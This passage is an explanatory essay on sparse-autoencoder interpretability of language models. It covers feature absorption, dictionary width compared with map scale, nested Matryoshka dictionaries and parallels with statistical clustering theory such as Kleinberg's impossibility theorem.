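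$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer ℓ for token *t*. The average is over 1,000 prompts, every token in them, and every position from that token onwards. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into next-token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "lightning" is roughly the one in which a small push most increases the model's chance of writing "lightning", now or later.

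Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, the directions don't depend on a seed or a sparsity penalty, and the model's vocabulary fixes how many there are. They do depend on other choices, including the set of prompts and the decision to average over them. To list the concepts in a particular activation, the researchers also have to choose how many directions may contribute. They usually allow 25 or fewer, a setting they call "somewhat arbitrary". Their main results held when they changed the number of prompts and some details of the calculation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) raises the more basic question of what an average over many activations captures, since a Jacobian describes the effects of small changes near one activation.

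The J-lens directions do identify something the model uses. In one experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part made of 16 J-lens directions, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped one item's J-lens part for another's, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

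Most of an ordinary dictionary's loss would depend on the remainder, which is nearly useless for this task. But the remainder has other uses, since the model could still write fluently when the researchers suppressed the J-lens part. In another test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense although "past" was not among the concepts that the J-lens picked out. The word appeared when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. So the model can use a grammatical feature that it isn't about to name, and the J-lens will miss it.

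The vocabulary also affects how a representation is divided up. When the researchers asked the model to count characters silently, the J-lens showed "forty" after a 40-character line, along with 39, 41, 43 and "fifty". If the count lies on a continuous curve, as it seems to in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these tokens correspond to points along the curve, much like the latents of a dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the restriction to single tokens as one of the method's main limitations.

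Whether later layers respond to a change in the activation doesn't depend on what the researcher hopes to learn, at least once the text is fixed. This standard can rule out some distinctions, such as most of the variation along the direction at layer 10 of GPT-2. It doesn't determine a single list of features, because end-to-end dictionaries from different seeds met it about equally well with different latents. Researchers also still choose which response to measure, and they would keep different parts of the same activation depending on whether they looked only at the next word, also at the layers in between, or at what the model is disposed to say later.

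## Feature absorption, or gaps in when a latent fires

Bricken and colleagues discovered the split in their base64 latents because one of them did not fire on strings it seemed to fit. Such a gap is harder to notice when a latent's label looks right almost everywhere. In *feature absorption*, a latent appears to track a general property but fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and studied it using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check.

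### The word "short"

The group used Gemma-2-2B and Google DeepMind's public dictionaries. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, the group trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled words. They then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

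For most letters, one or two latents were obvious candidates for detecting words that start with that letter. In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 would have.

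The researchers then *ablated* the latents active on "short", setting each to zero in turn and running the rest of the model. They measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, enough to cut the odds of "S" against a typical wrong letter by a factor of about 400. Ablating any other latent had an effect well under 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect of ablating it disappeared.

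The ablations show that Gemma uses the S direction on "short" too, and that the dictionary assigns it to another latent there. Without this evidence, one could suppose that latent 6510 was correct not to fire because Gemma hadn't registered "short" as an S-word by layer 3.

### Why the gap pays

Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **w** the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length one. The activation is **s** on other S-words, **s** + **w** on "short", and zero on everything else. The dictionary has one latent for each property, and a number *d* between 0 and 1 sets how much of the S direction the word latent has absorbed:

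| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Strength on other S-words | Strength on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-words | **s** − *d***w** | **s** | 1 | 1 − *d* |
| "short" | **w** | **w** + *d***s** | 0 | 1 |

On "short", the two contributions add up to (1 − *d*)**s** + **w** + *d***s**, which is **s** + **w** whatever *d* is, so the reconstruction is always perfect. The sparsity penalty does change. If a fraction $p_{11}$ of tokens are "short" and a fraction $p_{10}$ are other S-words, the average total strength is

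$$p_{11}(2-d)+p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as *d* goes from 0 to 1. With $p_{11}=0.1$ and $p_{10}=0.4$, which are far too high for real text but easy to follow, it falls from 0.6 to 0.5. At *d* = 1, the S latent never fires on "short".

There is a gap in this argument, because the word latent's decoder direction gets longer as *d* grows, and training usually keeps every direction at length one. With that restriction, the cost on "short" is the same as for the labrador latent that tilts towards "dog", and the average strength is

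$$p_{11}\left(1-d+\sqrt{1+d^2}\right)+p_{10}$$

which still falls all the way to *d* = 1, but only to 0.541 in the example. So absorption survives the correction with a little over half of the original saving.

Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty more when the word's own component is larger than the letter's. If the probe direction is the S feature's direction, latent 1085's cosine of 0.12 implies that the rest of the latent is about eight times as large as its S component. The reduction is then about 94% of the penalty for firing the S latent on "short", compared with 59% when the two components are equal. So a common property that makes up a small part of many distinctive words is an especially good candidate for absorption.

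Google DeepMind's dictionaries are trained with a penalty on the number of active latents, not their total strength. Partial absorption does not reduce this penalty, because both latents still fire, but with full absorption one fewer latent fires on each occurrence of "short". In a design that fixes the number of active latents, full absorption lets another latent fire instead.

Shi and colleagues point out that the derivation only compares dictionaries along one path, so it doesn't prove that the best dictionary overall absorbs anything. Dorrell's condition on nested latents partly addresses this limitation, as does a small experiment in the original paper, where Chanin and colleagues planted four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained a dictionary with four latents. When the features fired independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature (the child) fired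 only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present. There was a latent for every feature and no superposition, so neither a shortage of latents nor overlapping features can explain why the parent's latent stopped firing.

The parent's latent can also fire weakly instead of leaving a complete gap. When the parent's strength varied a little, its latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.22 when the child was also present. If the parent's strength dropped to 0.75 when the child was present, the latent did not fire. Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

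### How common the gaps are

To measure absorption across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a procedure:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one and add another only if it raises the F1 of the combination by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
3. Ablate the latents active on those words. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect beats the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

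The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. The procedure doesn't penalise ordinary splits. For example, one dictionary had separate latents for words beginning with a capital L and words beginning with a lowercase one, and the procedure would treat both as main latents.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary the group tested, including ones they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate rose with width and with sparsity, with the highest averages about 0.35. Both trends make sense, because a wide dictionary has more word-specific latents that can take over representing the letter, and a tight limit on active latents increases the benefit of silencing the general one. Shi and colleagues report a similar result from SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, where going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents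 worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka.

Peng and colleagues' general latent for "a" returned in their widest dictionary. This is compatible with the trend if sparsity matters more than width, because that dictionary also had more active latents.

The figure of 0.35 is rough. The researchers set the three thresholds by inspecting examples. They say nearby values work about as well, but they don't estimate how often the procedure misclassifies a word. They think it undercounts, because it misses words on which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has moved information about the letter to the position from which it will answer, so ablating anything at the word itself has little effect.

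The bigger limitation is the task, spelling, which has an unusually strict hierarchy with thousands of children, many of them words with their own token. There is no reason to expect the same absorption rate for a property like sarcasm. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test from letters to families of concepts. It measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, which Chanin and colleagues had suggested as a way to reach later layers, but it does not check whether the model uses that contribution.

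Researchers also use "absorption" for something close to the reverse. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when a single parent latent, such as "fruit", should replace separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose *k* of the children are present, each made of a shared direction of length one plus a component of its own of length α, and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost λ*k* and leave no error. The parent alone costs λ and leaves an error of α²*k*. The parent is cheaper once

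$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 0.5 and three children present, the switch comes at λ = 0.375. In dictionaries for Pythia-160m, the group compared how closely latents matched a family's shared direction and its members' directions. The differences ranked families largely as the theory predicted, including families they had not used to choose the measure. But pushing activations along a parent's direction raised the model's score for the parent category by the same median amount as pushing along a child's. They therefore attribute the effect to the family's shared subspace, not to a single parent latent.

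They distinguish this kind of absorption, where the best dictionary lacks the children, from the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measure, and say that claims about the two are difficult to reconcile. The difference also matters for perspectival realism, because a "fruit" latent that fires on every fruit only leaves out which fruit it is, while an S latent that doesn't fire on "short" wrongly suggests that the word doesn't start with S.

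### Partial views and distortions

A perspectival realist needs a way to tell a partial view from a mistaken one, or every defect in a dictionary could count as a perspective. Massimi's account of models as inferential blueprints suggests a test. A latent gives a *partial view* of a feature if the conclusions people may draw from it are all true, even if they are few, and *distorts* the feature if any are false.

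The base64 latent in the 512-latent dictionary passes. If it fires, the token is probably part of a base64 string, and if it doesn't, the token probably isn't. It doesn't show whether the string encodes plain text, but it doesn't lead to false conclusions. Latent 6510, labelled "starts with S", fails because it doesn't fire on "short". One would conclude from this that the model doesn't represent the word as starting with S, but the ablations show that it does.

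The label also leads to false predictions about interventions. Someone relying on it would expect suppressing latent 6510 to stop the model from treating any word as an S-word, but the latent doesn't fire on "short", so suppressing it there would change nothing. In a related experiment, Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's real first letter to zero and switched on the latent for a different letter. The model changed its answer completely for some words and not at all for others. The researchers didn't trace the failures to absorption, though absorption would produce this pattern.

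One could object that a latent not firing isn't a statement, so no false conclusion follows from it. Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, discusses the same issue for maps. He examines the Absence Intuition, that if a map has a marker for mountains, a place without the marker has no mountains. Ordinary sentences don't work this way, since calling one hill steep doesn't imply that the others are flat. Whether a latent is more like the marker or the sentence depends on how people use it. Even some maps mark only a selection of the restaurants in a town, and nobody infers that there are no others.

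In practice, researchers do treat latents like the marker. The encoder computes a value for every token, and F1 counts a latent's failure to fire on an S-word as an error. A more cautious user could draw conclusions only when a latent fires. Latent 6510 would then be a partial view, but a much less informative one, and the prediction about suppressing it would still be wrong.

### Everything not on the list

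A better objection starts from Dorrell, who argues that absorption is just feature splitting in which one of the specific categories is "not one of the other low-level categories". In the calculation above, when *d* reaches 1, one latent fires on "short" and the other on S-words except "short", so they never fire together. The two categories are mutually exclusive, like the letters and digits in base64. If the base64 split is an acceptable view of the network, it seems arbitrary to call the S-words split a distortion.

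The perspectival realist can then say that the label is wrong and the latent is fine. A corrected label would be "starts with S and has no latent of its own in this dictionary". The latent would then stay off only for words that don't start with S or that have their own latent, as "short" does. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines absorption as the failure of a parent concept's latent to fire on part of a child concept. This definition suits the reply because it applies only once someone has matched the latent to the parent concept, and with a different match there is no absorption.

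This reply is right about the dictionary as a whole. The reconstruction loses nothing, and adding up the contributions of all active latents along the S direction would recover it on "short" as on any other S-word. Dorrell is also right that the two effects have the same cause. But splits with the same cause can differ in whether their pieces match distinctions in the network, as these two do.

The split between base64 letters and digits matches a difference in the model's predictions, but the boundary around latent 6510 matches no difference in how the model spells. The model uses the S direction to name the first letter of "short", on one side of the boundary, and presumably does the same for "snake", on the other, although the words differ in meaning. The L-words are a third case, because "capital L" and "lowercase l" describe a difference between the tokens themselves, which would exist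 without any dictionary.

The corrected label can't be stated without mentioning the dictionary, because its exceptions are whichever words have latents that absorb the letter. A change in the dictionary's width or sparsity could change those exceptions without any change in the network. The corrected label would describe the latent accurately, but it would not name a feature. The original label named a good candidate for one, since the probe found its direction from labelled words and the ablation confirmed that the model uses it. Correcting the label therefore means accepting that the latent doesn't capture that feature.

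The dictionary alone also isn't enough to find the gap. The strongest examples for latent 6510 would all be S-words, so a researcher who labelled it from them would have no reason to suspect that it misses some. Chanin and colleagues found the gap with a classifier trained on human labels and with interventions, two methods that don't depend on the sparsity penalty. Massimi's view requires this kind of check between methods. The check was easy here because everybody knows that "short" starts with S.

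The charge of distortion therefore holds against a latent that people treat as the network's feature, but not against the dictionary as a whole or against splitting in general. This is awkward both for anyone who would call every latent a legitimate perspective and for the interest-relative reading. The gap matters to a researcher who wants to edit the model's spelling but not to one who only wants accurate reconstructions. It is a mistake either way, because the model relies on the S direction when it spells "short".

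## Is dictionary width like the scale of a map?

When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, it described the number of latents as a "knob" that sets the resolution at which researchers see the model. A small dictionary gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a large one gives a finer view with subtler properties. If this is right, splitting is harmless, just as a national road map that shows a city as a dot and a street map that shows its districts can both be accurate. Absorption fits the comparison less well, because a more detailed map shouldn't lose a town that a less detailed one shows.

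### Selective but accurate

Giere's comparison of models with maps in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) builds on an earlier paper. *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (Giere 2004) argues that a model represents an aspect of the world only when scientists use it to do so for some purpose. Someone studying Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, treats water as a collection of molecules, while someone studying flow through pipes treats it as a continuous fluid. These treatments don't conflict, because each scientist claims only that water resembles the model in certain respects.

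In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher compares choosing what to study with choosing what to map. The Carnegie Council's review of the book explains that maps reveal the interests of the society that makes them. Kitcher's *The Third Way* (2002) adds that a good map still has to meet an objective standard, although our concerns determine what that standard covers, such as what to include and how accurate to be. *Maps, narratives, and abstraction* (2008) gives the example of a map that can be wrong about the relative populations of Cleveland and Peoria, given its own rules for showing population, whatever its user wanted it for.

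Kitcher was arguing with Helen Longino, who thinks good representations of the same thing may be impossible to reconcile. He accepts that they may be partial and look very different, but in his *Reply to Helen Longino* (2002) he holds that all accurate maps, true statements and well-fitting models are consistent with each other. Scientists often accept conflicting theories, as when Bohr's model of the atom contradicted classical electromagnetism, but they usually take the conflict as a reason to amend one of them. So if two dictionaries contradict each other, Kitcher's version of the map comparison doesn't justify keeping both unchanged.

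In *From Vicious Circle to Infinite Regress, and Back Again* (1993), Bas van Fraassen makes a different point about maps. If he is lost and buys a map, he can't use it, however accurate it is, until he can point to a spot and say "I am there". A bigger map that shows him reading the first one doesn't help. He returned to the argument in *Scientific Representation* (2008).

To use a dictionary as a map, a researcher has to judge whether an activation comes from the kind of text that the dictionary covers, because the encoder assigns latents to any activation. Dorrell's latent for islands and beaches also fired inside nested indentation in code, where anyone who trusted its label would have misread the activation without noticing. Training produces only unnamed directions, and researchers label each latent after reading the text on which it fires.

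### Two maps of one region

Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Maps, models, and representation*, warn that comparing models with maps is only suggestive without an account of how maps represent. For scale, at least, one can be specific. Two good maps of a region at different scales normally meet four conditions:

- They show the same territory.
- One can derive the coarse map from the fine one.
- A known rule determines what the coarse map leaves out.
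- The maps don't contradict each other.

Dictionaries trained on the same layer and text are like maps of the same territory, but a map usually has one scale throughout and a dictionary doesn't. Training gives more latents to whatever is common, so a wide dictionary can have over a hundred latents for "the" and none for a rare subject. It is more like an atlas with street plans of a few cities and blank pages for some countries. A dictionary's width is its total number of latents, which indicates very little about its resolution in any one place.

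The condition that the coarse map be derivable is much harder to meet. Giere's water example shows why it matters. In principle, the molecular model can explain why the fluid model works so well, but no fluid model can produce Brownian motion. Giere thinks pointing out this asymmetry is as close as we can come to saying that water "really" is molecules. Someone with the finite-set reading would like to claim the same asymmetry between a wide dictionary and a narrow one.

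Composed latents are a problem for the map comparison, because a latent for blue squares belongs under both "blue" and "square", while a village on a map lies in only one county. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bart Bussmann and colleagues drew trees linking the latents of successively wider dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. Some latents had several parents, so to get a tree the group kept only the most similar parent for each. The general latent for "a" that Peng and colleagues saw vanish and return is also a problem, since it is like a county that appears on the national and local maps but not on the regional one.

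The best evidence that a smaller dictionary can be derived from a larger one comes from Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. They ranked the latents of a 65,536-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B by average squared strength, kept the top 16,384 and reduced the number of active latents in proportion. The cut-down dictionary reconstructed activations better than an ordinary one of the same size. Cutting down a 32,768-latent dictionary worked even better, probably because splitting spreads the importance of one latent over several. Mapmakers merge things as well as drop them, such as when they replace a group of buildings with one built-up area. Dropping latents can't merge eleven San Francisco latents into one, so it produces a useful small dictionary but not the one that training would have produced.

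A mapmaker might omit every road below a certain class and print the rule in the key. A researcher sets only the number of latents in a dictionary, and training determines what they are. Dictionaries tend to represent common and strong features first, but this tendency is too rough for us to predict that the latent for S-words will skip "short". Kitcher's remark that our concerns determine what a map omits is therefore only partly true of dictionaries, because nobody decided to omit "short".

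Omissions also do more damage in a dictionary than on a map. According to Metapsychology's review of *Scientific Perspectivism*, Giere argues that no model fits exactly, because what it leaves out is causally connected to what it includes. In feature hedging, a feature missing from the dictionary changes the direction of the latents that remain, whereas leaving railways off a road map doesn't usually change where the roads are drawn.

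The children's-stories model has a clear example of contradiction. A 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, which fired on "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent didn't fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. Read as maps, the two dictionaries conflict on whether the model treats Lily as a female name. As with the S-words, one could relabel the wider dictionary's latent, here as "other female words". But a road map with a category for "other roads" lists the exclusions in its key, which a dictionary lacks. By Kitcher's standard, one of the two maps needs correcting, presumably the more detailed one.

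If two maps disagree, someone can check them against the land. Researchers can check dictionaries in a similar way for a single property, as Chanin and colleagues did for the first letters of words, but nobody has surveyed everything a layer represents. Models that play board games allow a slightly fuller check because the position on the board is known exactly. But the position is a fact about the game, and the network may represent it in its own way.

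### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder has the nesting built in. Its latents have a fixed order, and training penalises the reconstruction error at several sizes at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first *m* latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. The full loss also has a small term to keep latents in use. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann's group used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents alone form a working dictionary, so the coarse map can, by design, be derived from the fine one.

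The loss also penalizes absorption. In the earlier "short" example, the S and word directions each have length one. If the first 2,048 latents include the S latent but not the "short" latent, the smallest dictionary's squared error on "short" is 1 when the S latent fires and 2 when it doesn't. An ordinary dictionary's loss has no term for a smaller dictionary's error, so the gap in the S latent doesn't increase it.

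The results fit this explanation. With 40 active latents per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary of similar design. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. It explained slightly less of the variance, 70% compared with 72%. In the children's-stories model, a nested dictionary with about 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words alongside separate ones for "Lily" and "Sue".

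It is less clear whether the training discovers a hierarchy in the network or imposes one. The group's test on synthetic data can't settle this, because they had arranged the features in a tree themselves. On a chess-playing model, where they could compare latents with the board, nested dictionaries did about as well as other designs, and somewhat worse when many latents were active.

Peter and Søgaard's results suggest that the researcher's choice of dictionary sizes creates the sharp boundaries between levels, but not the tendency to put important latents first. They trained nested dictionaries with sizes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 and measured how strongly latents fired at each position in the order. The strengths formed a distinct plateau for each size. When they instead drew a size at random at every training step, the plateaus disappeared, although the strongest latents still came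 first.

The number and weighting of the levels also involve trade-offs. When Bussmann's group gave the larger sizes more weight, the reconstructions preserved more of the model's predictive performance, but absorption increased. Using ten levels instead of five reduced absorption slightly but also lowered predictive performance. The group chose five as a reasonable balance, which is sensible for a tool but isn't evidence that the network has five levels of generality.

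An atlas publisher also chooses how many scales to print, though, and that doesn't make the counties less real. The absorption test relies on classifiers trained on human labels that contain no information about nesting, so the general first-letter latents do seem to match something in the network. These general latents may be discoveries even if the levels are not. Discovering the hierarchy would mean finding the same specific latents under the same general ones after changing the seed and the dictionary sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nested training doesn't guarantee even that the same important latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

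Nesting may also replace one distortion with another. The innermost dictionary has to reconstruct activations on its own with 2,048 latents, and Chanin and colleagues found the most hedging in ordinary dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer for the same model. The general latents should therefore lean towards the specific features that the inner dictionary lacks, unless the losses at the larger sizes correct them.

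### How long is the coast?

Scale matters in a stranger way for coastlines. Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that the measured length of a coast depends on the length of the ruler, and Benoit Mandelbrot made the problem famous in 1967. Britain's coast is about 2,400 km long when measured in steps of 200 km, 2,800 km in steps of 100 km, and 3,400 km in steps of 50 km, because shorter steps follow more of the bays. The length keeps growing roughly as

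$$L(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\,1-D}$$

where ε is the ruler's length and *D* is a constant called the *fractal dimension*. These figures give a *D* of about 1.25, so each halving of the ruler adds about 19%. A smoother coast has a *D* closer to 1. There is no true length for the measurements to approach, yet *D* is a stable fact about the coast that nobody chose.

This model is attractive to a perspectival realist. Perhaps a network has no definite number of features, but there is a fact about how the number grows as the dictionary widens. The researcher sets the total number of latents, so one has to measure something else to find that growth.

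Reconstruction error is an obvious candidate for a quantity that depends on dictionary width as a coastline's measured length depends on the scale of a map. If it did, it would change by the same percentage each time the width doubled. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, however, the improvements in error shrank as the dictionaries grew. That looks more like an error that levels off, although the number of active latents also changed over the first few doublings.

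Peter and Søgaard found a pattern that was fairly consistent across dictionary widths. When they ranked latents by firing frequency, the frequency in the middle of the ranking fell approximately as a power of the rank. The exponents were between −1.00 and −1.20 for dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. The decline was slightly less steep in larger dictionaries, and the rarest latents fired even less often than the power law predicts. Word frequencies in ordinary text also fall with an exponent near −1, so the pattern may come more from language than from the network.

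Counting the latents for one subject would be closer to measuring one coast. Across Claude 3 Sonnet's three dictionaries, the number of San Francisco latents grew as the width to the power 0.5 from the smallest to the middle dictionary, and 0.8 from the middle to the largest. Two steps for a subject that researchers picked out by browsing can't establish a constant exponent.

Continuous features offer the best theoretical case for the comparison. When only a few latents can fire at once on such a feature, the number needed to cover it grows with accuracy, at a rate that depends on the feature's dimension and the number of active latents. Someone who knew the number of active latents could therefore work out the dimension from the rate, whichever latents the dictionary used. But this growth may not happen in practice. It stopped early when Michaud and colleagues varied the points' distance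 from the origin, and it didn't appear in the character-count latents of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

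## How statisticians treat the number of clusters

Statisticians were arguing about how many groups a data set contains long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. *Cluster analysis* divides data into groups of similar items, such as plants into species or customers into market segments, and the analyst has to choose the number of groups or a rule for picking it. This is similar to choosing a dictionary's width, and in one special case the two choices are the same.

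### Dictionaries with one active latent

The best-known method, *k-means*, takes a number *k* from the user and places *k* centres so as to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre:

$$\sum_{i} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{c}_{a(i)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_{a(i)}$ is the centre nearest to point $\mathbf{x}_i$. If the centres are the directions of the latents, this is the reconstruction error of a dictionary of width *k* that activates exactly one latent on each input, always at strength 1. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) writes k-means in this form, and Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show that sparse autoencoders generalise k-means.

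A real latent can also vary in strength. If its direction **d** has length one and it fires at the best non-negative strength, the error on an activation **x** is

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2-\max(0,\ \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$$

so the dictionary groups activations by direction and ignores their distance from the offset. Dorrell's limit of one latent per ray is then a clustering with a separate cluster for every direction that occurs.

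Most dictionaries activate many latents at once, so they match clustering less closely. Budd and colleagues show that a TopK encoder divides the activation space into regions, one for each set of latents that can be active together. Six latents with two active allow 15 such sets, and the coloured shapes would use nine of them. Width therefore equals the number of clusters only when one latent fires at a time, and the statisticians' results apply to other dictionaries only by analogy.

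### Two groups or six

Suppose a data set in a plane has two broad groups, centred 10 units to the left and right of the origin. Each contains three equally common subgroups at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 2 units from the group's centre. Points scatter around their corner with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. With plenty of data, the best k-means solutions are as follows:

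| Clusters | Mean squared error | Equally good solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.08 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.08 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 11 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.076 | unlimited |
| 12 | 0.055 | unlimited |

The error keeps falling after six clusters because an extra centre can always divide a subgroup's scattered points in two. It reaches zero when every point has its own cluster, so going by fit alone always means choosing the largest number available.

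The usual remedy is to set a penalty for each cluster and choose the number of clusters that minimises the error plus the total penalty. Here, any penalty between 1 and 100 gives two clusters, and any penalty between about 0.004 and 1 gives six. No penalty makes three, four or five clusters the unique best answer.

Another remedy is to collect a new sample and see whether the same clusters recur. With four clusters, one can split each broad group into a pair and a single (nine ways), or split one group completely and leave the other whole (two ways). All eleven solutions have the same error, so chance variation in the sample determines which one is chosen, much as the random seed determines which latents cover a plane. The best solutions with two and six clusters are unique, so they recur every time.

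A person who wants a short summary may reasonably set a higher penalty for each additional cluster than a person who wants detail, but no penalty makes four clusters the best answer for these data. A perspectival realist should want about this much dependence on interests, since the two answers that remain possible both describe real groups, one nested in the other.

The count also depends on the kind of description. If the two triangles are the same way up, a dictionary with two active latents per point could use five latents, one for each broad group and one for each corner. A latent for any one of the six clusters would then be a composed latent, like "blue square".

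### Kleinberg's theorem

It would be convenient to have one rule that found the right clusters in any data set. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers rules that take the distances between points and return a division into clusters. He proposes three conditions that seem reasonable:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters.
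- *Richness*: for every possible division of the points, some set of distances produces it.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart, the clusters don't change.

Kleinberg proves that no clustering rule can satisfy richness, consistency and scale invariance together. Nested groups show why. By richness, the rule must return two broad groups for some distances and their six subgroups for others. By consistency, it must then return the two groups whenever each is tight enough and they are far enough apart, and likewise for the six subgroups. When the two groups meet their requirement and the subgroups are far tighter still, the rule returns two. If every distance is then multiplied by a large enough number, the subgroups become far enough apart while remaining tight enough, so the rule must return six. But scale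 invariance requires it to return the same two groups as before.

Any two of the conditions can be satisfied together. Kleinberg showed this with *single linkage*, which joins the closest points first and continues until a stopping rule applies. Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. Fixing a dictionary's width is something like stopping at a fixed number of clusters, and Dorrell's test, which accepts any reconstruction within λ of its target, resembles stopping at a fixed distance.

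Consistency is the least convincing condition. Suppose a rule returns the two broad groups, and we then shrink only the distances within each subgroup until there are six tight groups. Consistency requires the rule to still return the original two, because all the shrinking happened inside them. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) objects to the condition for this reason and proposes a weaker one. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David think the impossibility is mostly an artefact of asking for a function that returns one clustering. They write similar conditions for measures that score a proposed clustering, and these conditions don't conflict. Such a measure can also give high scores to two clusterings of the same data.

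The theorem shows that any rule using only distances needs some convention about scale or the number of clusters if it must give a single answer. It doesn't show that clusters are subjective. Any rule for choosing a dictionary's width from the activations alone probably needs such a convention too.

### True for what purpose

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, gives an example in which the number of clusters is ambiguous even to someone who knows exactly how the data were generated. The points come from five bell-shaped distributions, but two share a centre, so the combined distribution has only four peaks. Two of the peaks have no deep valley between them, so there are three dense regions. K-means with five centres gives five clusters, but they don't match the five distributions. A researcher who wants to represent each point by a nearby centre should still prefer the k-means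 clusters.

Hennig concludes that truth in clustering depends on the aim. He distinguishes *realist* aims, where researchers hope to discover groups that already exist, from *constructive* aims, where they want a convenient division whether or not real groups exist. Someone who will show users one image from each cluster needs clusters that a single member represents well. This requirement doesn't suit a biologist looking for species, because a species may vary enormously and k-means would split it into several clusters. Researchers with realist aims must still decide which kind of group they want, since biologists find clusters at the level of subspecies, species and families, and social scientists can define classes by property, occupation or education.

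This sounds like the interest-relative reading, and Hennig does doubt that any division has special authority for matching a reality independent of observers. But he adds a constraint from the philosopher Hasok Chang, who takes reality to be whatever is not subject to one's will. Researchers often see the clusters their chosen method gives and realise they asked for the wrong thing. Once they fix a definition of a cluster, however, the data determine the answer. In Hennig's example, "How many peaks?" and "How many dense regions?" have different answers because they are different questions, and a realist can accept both answers.

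von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, draw the practical conclusion. They argue that nobody can compare clustering algorithms fairly without asking why the user wants clusters, and that the search for an algorithm that is best for every field is hopeless. They would prefer a taxonomy of clustering problems, with a suitable way of evaluating each type. Leask and colleagues' advice about dictionary width is similar.

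Hennig's example also raises a problem for the finite-set reading. Anyone who claims that a network has a definite number of features has to define a feature precisely enough that counting components, peaks and dense regions can't give three different numbers.

### Counts that grow with the data

A *mixture model* gives such a definition of clusters. It assumes that every point comes from one of several subpopulations, called *components*, and that the points in each component follow a distribution of a known shape, such as a bell curve. The number of components is then a fact about how the data arose, and one might expect a large enough sample to reveal it.

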